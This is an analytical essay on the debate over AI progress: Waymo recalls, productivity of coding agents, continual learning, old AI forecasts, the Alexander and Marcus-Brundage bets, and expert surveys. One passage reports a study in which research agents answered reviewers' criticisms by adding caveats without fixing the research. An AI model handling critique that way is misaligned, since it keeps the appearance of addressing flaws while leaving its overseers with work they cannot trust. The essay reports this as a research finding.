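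Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the state's regulator. From July to September 2026, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California, counting even the slightest contact. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The driverless service still depended on remote staff, who helped a stopped car about 4 times per 100 rides, or about once every 200 miles. The rate of help per mile was no lower than in the previous quarter.

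### Repairs on the road

By June 2026 Waymo had recalled its cars six times, according to The American Bazaar (2026). For software faults, a recall usually means an update. One of them followed 13 cases in which cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, describes what happened:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures.
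- On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that closed a lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.
- Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, between 16 and 29 June, installed new software on every car capable of driverless operation.

Waymo told SFist that its cars pass construction zones safely more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, 13 failures in 38 days is about one failure per 29,000 passes. The rate on freeways was probably higher, since the 10,000 includes ordinary streets. The failures were also clustered, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same construction zone, though an update can also correct all of them at once.

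Waymo dealt with floods partly by making the task easier. In April 2026 a car in San Antonio slowed but kept going into water that its software had flagged as possibly too deep. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that Waymo removed roads at high risk of flooding from its service areas while it worked on a fix.

The least successful repair concerns school buses. In late 2025 schools in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, including one while a student was crossing the road. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

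If Waymo is right, the problem took several repairs over a few months, which looks like an engineering shortfall. The cars often slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on, so they could evidently detect it. In at least one case, in January 2026, the car stopped and a remote employee wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

### Which account of the delay held up

Rare events caused much of the delay in driverless cars, as pessimists predicted, and they still cause most of the failures that make the news. Optimists underestimated this problem and got their dates wrong, but they were right that the delay did not show driverless cars to be impossible. Waymo's service shows that a system built on learned networks can carry the public through city traffic without a driver.

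The existence proof applies only to self-driving with detailed maps and remote helpers, in areas the company selects. Engineers call this level 4, so LeCun is still right that there are no level-5 cars.

### More code than finished software

Developers have adopted AI faster than most professions, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier.

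Three generations of coding tools together raised the number of commits (recorded changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for users) by 30%. The table shows the separate effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, and of agents that write code alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Simple model of autocomplete |
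|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +30% |
| Requests to merge code | +11% | +65% | +19% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +9% |

The last column follows from a formula that economists use when one kind of work cannot easily replace another. With the values that Demirer and colleagues estimated, it is

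Y = (0.75 U⁻³ + 0.25 H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here U is the output of the previous stage, H is the human effort at this stage, and Y is the result, each relative to its level before the tool was introduced. If H stays at 1, Y cannot exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, however large U becomes. Even unlimited code would therefore raise this stage's output by at most 59%.

The agents exceeded this ceiling, raising the number of files changed by 187%. Demirer and colleagues explain that agents also do part of the later work, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over more stages. The ceiling therefore comes from a particular division of labour and is weak evidence of what AI can do. Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula is very simple, and they chose its two parameters to fit five figures.

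The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them. These figures exclude software that companies write for themselves, for which the results could be different.

Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the comparison may still overstate the effects. In a randomised trial from 2025, which Demirer and colleagues cite, agentic tools made experienced developers 19% slower. Those tools were older, but randomised trials better separate a tool's effect from the enthusiasm of the people who choose it. Experience also seems to matter. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the more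 experienced got the productivity gains.

### Two research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to the web and to powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

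The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six measurements, found that none worked, and concluded that no such measurement would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Pessimists make the same mistake when they infer a limit from a few failures.

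Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use. Other AI programs reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train better researchers. That would work only if the reviewing programs can recognise good research, which this experiment can't show because both papers were bad.

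Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. However, the papers were clearly poor, and a run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. This is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because the failure is new and developers have had little time to work on it. The researchers surveyed twelve collaborators before the experiment, and most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors too.

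### The model or the organisation around it

When a system in use performs poorly, the cause may lie outside the model. A company may have too few people to review code, or a remote employee may give a self-driving car the wrong guidance. But these causes are often connected to flaws in the model. People have to review AI-written code partly because they can't trust it, so a better model would also reduce the backlog of code to review.

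Changing one thing at a time can separate the causes. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents ample time and money, so shortages of either can't explain the rejections, and changing both the model and the software made little difference. In the coding data, adopters of Claude Code published 29% more releases, while adopters of OpenAI's Codex published hardly any more. This suggests that the tool matters as well as the organisation, but the two groups of developers may also have differed. A better test would give one team a stronger model but the same review process, and another team more reviewers but the same model.

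### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so if a user tells it that a client dislikes phone calls, it starts the next conversation without that fact unless other software puts it in the prompt. A new employee would remember it. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," said Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in an interview quoted in Founding Fuel's *Are LLMs Just Clever Parrots?* (2025). He was describing a lack of continual learning.

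The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted that interview, has compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves, and the next gets only written notes on what went wrong. No one would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what the world will do in response, so it has no goal and nothing to correct it when it acts. According to Founding Fuel, he considers language models a dead end. Karpathy's complaint could still describe an engineering shortfall, but Sutton objects to the whole approach.

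Developers already train models on the results of the models' own actions, which partly answers Sutton. Karpathy objects that models learn very little from each attempt this way, since a long attempt may get only one score, for its final answer. The training then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. An optimist can reply that mistakes also appear in failed attempts, so training over many attempts tends to discourage them. But that takes far more practice than a person needs.

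The usual workaround is to give the model a memory, using software that stores notes, searches them, and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. Better memory can matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Long prompts also help, but they are limited. A million tokens hold about 750,000 words, which is less than eight weeks of work at 20,000 words a day. After that, something has to be summarised, and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Notes also suit facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls, better than skills that are hard to put into words.

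The direct approach is to keep changing the parameters. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to numbers and then to add two, and learning the second task destroyed its ability to do the first. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the problem by protecting the parameters that mattered most for the old task A while the network learned a new task B. They minimised

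L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how important that parameter was to the old task. λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. If λ is too high, the network learns little, and if it is too low, the network forgets. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a language model to write its own study material and use it to update its parameters. The model absorbed new facts better, but it still tended to forget earlier ones as the updates accumulated.

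Neural networks still forget old material when they are trained on new material, despite more than thirty years of research, and this is some evidence of a fundamental limit. But for most of that time, few companies needed to solve the problem, because they could retrain a network on old and new data together. Major funding and effort came much later.

A fair test would put a system in a job for six months without its developer retraining it. To pass, the system would have to improve on new tasks in that job about as much as a capable new employee, without getting worse at what it could already do. A model with fixed parameters and excellent notes might pass. Passing would refute the claim that no system built around a language model can learn on the job, though Sutton could still say that the model itself had learned nothing.

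### Jagged ability

The word "jagged" describes the unevenness that Rodney Brooks pointed out in machines. According to The Yale Review, an AI system may solve a very hard problem and fail at an easier one that looks similar. Optimists and pessimists can then use true examples to support opposite conclusions. If a system succeeds at 900 of 1,000 tasks, an optimist can cite the 900 successes and a pessimist the 100 failures, but neither set alone shows how common failures are.

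Jagged ability does the most harm in jobs that need every skill at once. Suppose a job requires ten skills, and a system has a 95% chance of success on nine of them but only 20% on the tenth. If the chances are independent, it completes the whole job 13% of the time. Raising the weak skill to 95% would increase that to 60%. A job may therefore seem far out of reach until developers fix one weakness, and excellent test scores on the other nine skills are weak evidence that the system will complete the whole job.

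Mitchell writes in the same essay that the strange failures have not gone away as the systems have improved. This is true in general, but many particular failures have gone. For example, irrelevant details no longer cause a large drop in scores on school word problems in English. People who search for failures will find some as long as any are left, so finding new ones doesn't show that the failure rate has stayed the same. Researchers could measure progress better by testing each new model on a fixed list of old failures and on a fresh random sample of ordinary tasks.

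## Past predictions, bets and expert surveys

Optimists and pessimists have forecast AI progress since the 1950s, and many of their forecasts are now old enough to check. The table lists some of the best known.

| Forecast | Systems it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Any computer | It took 40 years |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years | Any machine | Still not true in 2026 |
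| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program will work out what "pen" means in a certain sentence | Any program, including ones nobody had written | Language models can do this |
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972: explicit rules will not capture ordinary language or expert judgement | Programs that follow rules about their subject | Such programs mostly stalled, but networks that learn from examples did much better |
| Lighthill, 1973: researchers will abandon general-purpose robots within 25 years | Programs meant to work outside one narrow field | Researchers carried on |
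| Marcus, 2022: deep learning may be near diminishing returns, and needs symbolic AI | Neural networks without symbolic methods | Large gains followed, partly from tools and new kinds of training |

### Optimists' dates

Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Most psychological theories never took that form. A computer arguably did prove an important new theorem, but not until 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s.

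Simon extrapolated from programs that searched for solutions using rules of thumb. Search turned out to be enough for chess, but Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second on special chips. So Simon was roughly right about the method but greatly underestimated how much computation it needed.

Elon Musk, who also missed his dates for driverless cars, made a similar mistake more recently. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus quotes Musk's 2024 guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. An investor offered to raise Marcus's bet against the forecast to $10 million. Musk argued that the computing power used for AI was growing tenfold every nine months or so, but nobody could work out a date from that without knowing how much computing power the goal required, and nobody knew. At the end of 2025, people were still better than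 AI at many jobs, so the forecast failed on any ordinary reading, although Musk had given no test for "smarter".

### Pessimists' reasons

Bar-Hillel's example was a story about a boy who finds his toy box. When the story says "The box was in the pen," any reader knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could work this out. The program would need general knowledge about the sizes of things, and he called the idea of giving a computer a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". He was right that translation needs such knowledge but overestimated how hard it would be to supply. Language models pick up much of it from ordinary text, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for them.

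Dreyfus argued that experts rely mostly on know-how, which they gain from experience and can't put into rules. He thought AI researchers were assuming that all knowledge can be formalised and that the mind works by formal rules. He was right that Simon's predictions would not come true on time, and right about the weakness of symbolic AI. But although he called his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, his reasons were arguments against hand-written rules about a subject, and gave little reason to doubt computers in general. A neural network runs on an ordinary computer and learns from examples, much as Dreyfus said people do. The computer follows exact rules for multiplying numbers, but nobody has to write rules for recognising a face.

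(Dreyfus lost a chess game to a program called Mac Hack in 1967. People still cite this against him, but he protested that he had never said computers would be unable to play chess.)

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council that funded it. His main objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) involves

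35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵

sequences. At Deep Blue's speed, checking them all would take about 160 days. Alpha-beta pruning, a method that programmers already used in 1973, skips moves that cannot affect the choice. At best, it reduces the number to about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, which takes half a second. But the number still grows exponentially, and in Go, where a player often has 200 or more moves, pruning was never enough.

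Lighthill accepted that detailed knowledge of a subject could keep a search manageable, but he argued that a general program would need more knowledge than people could enter by hand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players with networks that had learned which moves were worth considering. Lighthill and Bar-Hillel had both identified a real obstacle but assumed that people would have to enter the knowledge to overcome it. Minsky and Papert's doubts about networks with hidden layers were similar, since they rested on the lack of a good training method. Because of Lighthill's report, the British government ended support for AI research at most universities, and those cuts made the pessimistic forecast more likely to come true for a while.

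In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022), Marcus argued that scaling laws might not last, that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that it suited tasks where mistakes don't matter much. This was wrong as a forecast of the next few years, since GPT-4 appeared a year later and reasoning models followed. His complaint about reliability has held up much better, because models still generate confident-sounding falsehoods. The headline of his February 2025 commentary in Fortune included the claim that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". That claim is easier to defend, but it covers only one way of improving neural networks.

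In January 2020 Marcus published simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 completed badly, such as one about adding a trophy to two others. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave nine of them to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. The same model got about four and a half out of six on a later set that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's.

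Alexander's test is good evidence that many of the GPT models' failures were temporary, but it probably overstates the improvement. Marcus chose the prompts because the old models had failed them. A model's answers are partly random, so even the old models would probably have got a few right on a second try. Running the old and new models side by side would have separated progress from luck. Alexander acknowledged that his test left open whether GPT models lack some essential part of human intelligence.

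### Why famous forecasts are a biased sample

People remember forecasts that failed in an amusing way and forget the sensible ones, which can make both critics and optimists seem less accurate than they were. Suppose that critics made 100 forecasts and 70 were right. If people remember half of the wrong forecasts but only one in twenty of the right ones, they will remember 15 wrong forecasts and three or four right ones. The critics will then seem to have been wrong about 80% of the time, when they were wrong 30% of the time.

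Claims about limits are also at a disadvantage because one counterexample can refute them, but only a proof can confirm them. Almost all the settled ones have therefore turned out to be false. Alexander wrote in 2025 that AI had so far managed everything that people said it could never do without "real understanding". A list of settled claims leaves out those that nobody has refuted yet, some of which may be true. Optimists are at a disadvantage when they set deadlines, because a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

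In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to get a fairer sample by collecting 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 16 to 25 years away, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because it is near enough to interest people but too far off to be proved wrong soon.

A better method is to make many forecasts with probabilities and score all of them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including mathematics and game play. In each, the author chose one task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. A result far from this would suggest that the author was too optimistic or too pessimistic, although ten forecasts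 are too few to show much. The author scored the forecasts in August with a lot of help from AI models, so the scores depend partly on AI's assessment of AI progress.

### A bet about pictures

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means combining parts correctly. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. A reader called Vitor thought they arose because the system lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving them would be about as hard as building AGI.

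They agreed to bet $100. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms:

- On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would receive five prompts, such as one for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail.
- The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt.
- Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was right in every detail for three of the five prompts.
- The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

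In September 2022 Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had already met the bet's standard. His readers objected, so Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, had its staff grade the pictures. They accepted the pictures for only one of the three prompts he had claimed, because the llama had no clear bell and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

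| Date | Model | Prompts passed, and who judged |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The best available | 0 (Alexander) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 (Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won) |

In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, another reader gave Imagen 3 four out of five. Forecasters were also too optimistic about the timing. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Surge's chief executive during 2023, but none did.

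Alexander was therefore right about 2025 but wrong about "a few months". Writing down the terms also exposed disagreements that the word "compositionality" had hidden. The judges had to decide how red a red basketball must be, and Surge AI had to decide whether the man or the cat should wear the top hat in one prompt.

The standard was also lower than it sounds. Suppose a model draws any given scene correctly only 10% of the time. The chance that at least one picture in ten is right is

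1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and the chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is then about 77%. A model that was usually wrong could thus have won the bet. ChatGPT did much better than this, since it drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. A model with a 10% success rate would do that once in 100,000 attempts.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the model had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that it failed on a more complicated prompt of his own.

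Leaked prompts can't fully explain the success, though. Marcus reports that the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is about as complicated as the prompts in the bet. The evidence fits a general ability that breaks down as scenes become more complicated or less natural. Alexander compares this to a person trying to hold too much in working memory, and expects models to improve once they can draw a scene in stages and check it. Marcus attributes these failures to limitations inherent in LLMs, and predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

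Even if that prediction comes true, it can't show that the limitation is inherent. Alexander's win in the 2022 bet has a similar weakness, because the terms allowed any kind of model. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it, while ChatGPT 4o draws pictures with the same kind of token-by-token prediction that it uses for text. The result therefore can't show whether size alone would have solved the problem, as Alexander had suggested in 2022, or whether the change of design was necessary.

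### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024 Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by that date. They sort the tasks by the human ability required:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
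- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-level books, write Oscar-level screenplays, make Nobel-level discoveries, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The terms specify much that arguments about AGI usually leave vague. The ten tasks must not require ten completely separate systems. Each should take no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges, whom both men must accept, can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last task, the two bettors limited it to 20 papers that rely mainly on results already in computer-checkable libraries, and the AI has to convert all 20.

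If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. An ordinary gambler would need to be at least 91% sure of winning (20/22) to take Brundage's side. That is a demanding forecast, because at least two of the eight successes he needs must come from the four hardest tasks. Even if the other six were certain and each of those four had a 50% chance, Brundage would win only 69% of the time. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, so they expected progress, but probably not enough to meet the bet's high bar by its early deadline.

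The bet is still open. GPT-6 Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that AI is much closer to completing the video game task, though those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. AI has also produced computer-checked proofs, which is encouraging for the mathematics task. But the research agents whose papers reviewers rejected in 2026 were far from making a Nobel-level discovery. Whether a book is "Pulitzer-caliber" will depend heavily on the judges.

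Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They disagree about whether AI will reach that milestone by the end of 2027. The bet allows any AI system, including the kind of hybrid Marcus recommends. If such a hybrid did eight of the tasks, he would lose the bet but could still be right about neural networks on their own.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because progress in robot hardware is hard to predict, but others have included them. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which sets criteria for each task, requires a robot to unload a dishwasher at close to human speed without breaking anything. It also requires a score above 80% on every subject in a large set of exam questions, which is much harder than an average above 80%. Because a payment many years away is a weak incentive, the offer includes the option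 of a series of two-year contracts.

### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by a panel of 24 researchers, along with a survey that 475 people answered (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, a fifth in corporate research, and a fifth were students. In the most quoted result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

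Three news outlets described this question in three different ways:

| Outlet | What respondents supposedly doubted |
|---|---|
| Gizmodo | Scaling up current approaches to AI |
| Live Science | Scaling up large language models |
| Scientific American | Neural networks alone |

Only Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* stayed close to the question's original wording. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question to one kind of model. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* widened it to all neural networks and left out scaling. LeCun, for example, could answer "very unlikely" about language models while expecting a different kind of neural network to succeed.

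The original wording is also unclear. "Current approaches" might or might not include tools, scaffolds and reasoning models, which were new when the panel was working. "Scaling up" might mean training larger networks or giving them more computing time per question. An optimist who expected success from larger models, reinforcement learning and better memory combined could honestly give either answer.

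The sample is also a problem because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. Gizmodo and Live Science both report 76% of 475 people, but fewer may have answered the question about AGI, and those who did may have had stronger opinions than the rest. If only 31% answered it too, the 76% would be about 112 people.

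Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. This supports Scientific American's account that the field wants more symbolic AI, but the question was separate from the one about scaling. The panel also saw no intrinsic obstacle so far to machines with human-level performance, in its chapter on embodied AI. Respondents could therefore doubt scaling and still think another design would work.

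Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, told Live Science that current networks are large circuits through which information flows forward. He said some concepts need enormous circuits of this kind, which end up as something like a huge lookup table with gaps. He cited the Go programs that ordinary players can beat, and KataGo's failures support him. But the network that was trained on clock arithmetic learned a compact general rule, and a chain of thought lets a model reuse its circuit many times. Russell's argument is stronger evidence than the 76% because he names a kind of system and a mechanism that researchers can test.

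Henry Kautz, who led the panel's chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems and perceptions lag the technology by a year or two. If he is right, many respondents were judging the models of 2023. Live Science reported that some respondents saw GPT-5's absence as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it later in 2025.

### Forecasting panels and their record

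*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of reaching "high-level machine intelligence", roughly the ability to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that the 2022 answers were not firmly grounded.

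The wording of the question affects the answers even more than the year of the survey. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. That is nearly 70 years later than the median answer for tasks, although the two dates should be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record on other subjects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The forecasts use a strict definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform all but the top tenth of professionals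 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. A person who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The averages also hide large disagreements. In a 2025 round of the panel, a quarter of the experts put AI's chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

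Nobody yet has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, but the institute's shorter-term forecasts can be scored. In 2022 it asked experts and superforecasters about four AI results by mid-2025, and in 2025 it reviewed their answers. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The institute wrote in 2026 that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

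These forecasters were too pessimistic about tests, but AI's abilities are so uneven that this doesn't prove they are too pessimistic about AGI. Surveys of researchers may also be biased toward optimism, because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it.

### How long might a new paradigm take?

Many pessimists conclude that AGI must be far away because it will need a new paradigm, meaning a basic method as different from today's as language models were from earlier networks. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) argues that this doesn't follow. The last discovery of that size, the transformer, came nine years before he wrote, and modern deep learning about sixteen. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

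One way to justify the rule is to assume that the present falls at a random point in the gap between two discoveries. If t years have passed since the last one and x years remain, the fraction t/(t + x) is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. This gives

Pr[the wait is longer than x years] = t / (t + x)

The formula gives the wait a 50% chance of being shorter than t, a 25% chance of being shorter than t/3, and a 25% chance of being longer than 3t. The t/3 figure matches Alexander's estimate of a 25% chance within about three years for a discovery as big as the transformer, or five years for one as big as deep learning.

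| A discovery as big as | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of taking more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on how big a discovery one thinks AGI needs, which pessimists and optimists already disagree about. It also depends on when someone applies the rule. Alexander dates multi-layer networks to 1967. In 1968, the rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1969, but the next one on his list is deep learning in 2010. In 1990, it would have given even odds by 2013, which is quite close to the actual date.

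Averaging over several gaps gives a less hopeful result. From the first neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer in 2017, the three gaps in his list average about 20 years. If discoveries arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one within three years is 1 − e^(−3/20), or 14%.

Alexander considers the objection that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the gaps between discoveries about the same length. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI itself may soon speed up the work, so he regards Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait. His view is plausible, but the shorter gaps at the end of his list are weak evidence for it. The recent entries, such as chain of thought, look smaller than the early ones. The list also includes only precursors of language models, so it leaves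 out the paradigms that failed.

There may also be a delay between a discovery and its use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Alexander says that companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computing power. A lack of computing power also helps to explain the 43-year gap before deep learning, since the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for it. Alexander expects that if language models stop improving, companies will try the alternatives they already have and soon find one that works. LeCun's JEPA is one such alternative, but nobody knows whether any of them would continue the trend.

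Alexander's argument succeeds against people who treat "AGI needs a new paradigm" as proof that AGI is decades away. It doesn't show that a new paradigm will probably come soon, since his own rule implies a 75% chance that a discovery like the transformer takes more than three years. He also assumes that one discovery will be enough. If such discoveries arrive at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 28%, but the chance of at least two is about 4%. Pessimists who think AGI needs separate breakthroughs in, say, continual learning and physical understanding therefore have good reason to expect a longer wait, unless a single discovery supplies both.
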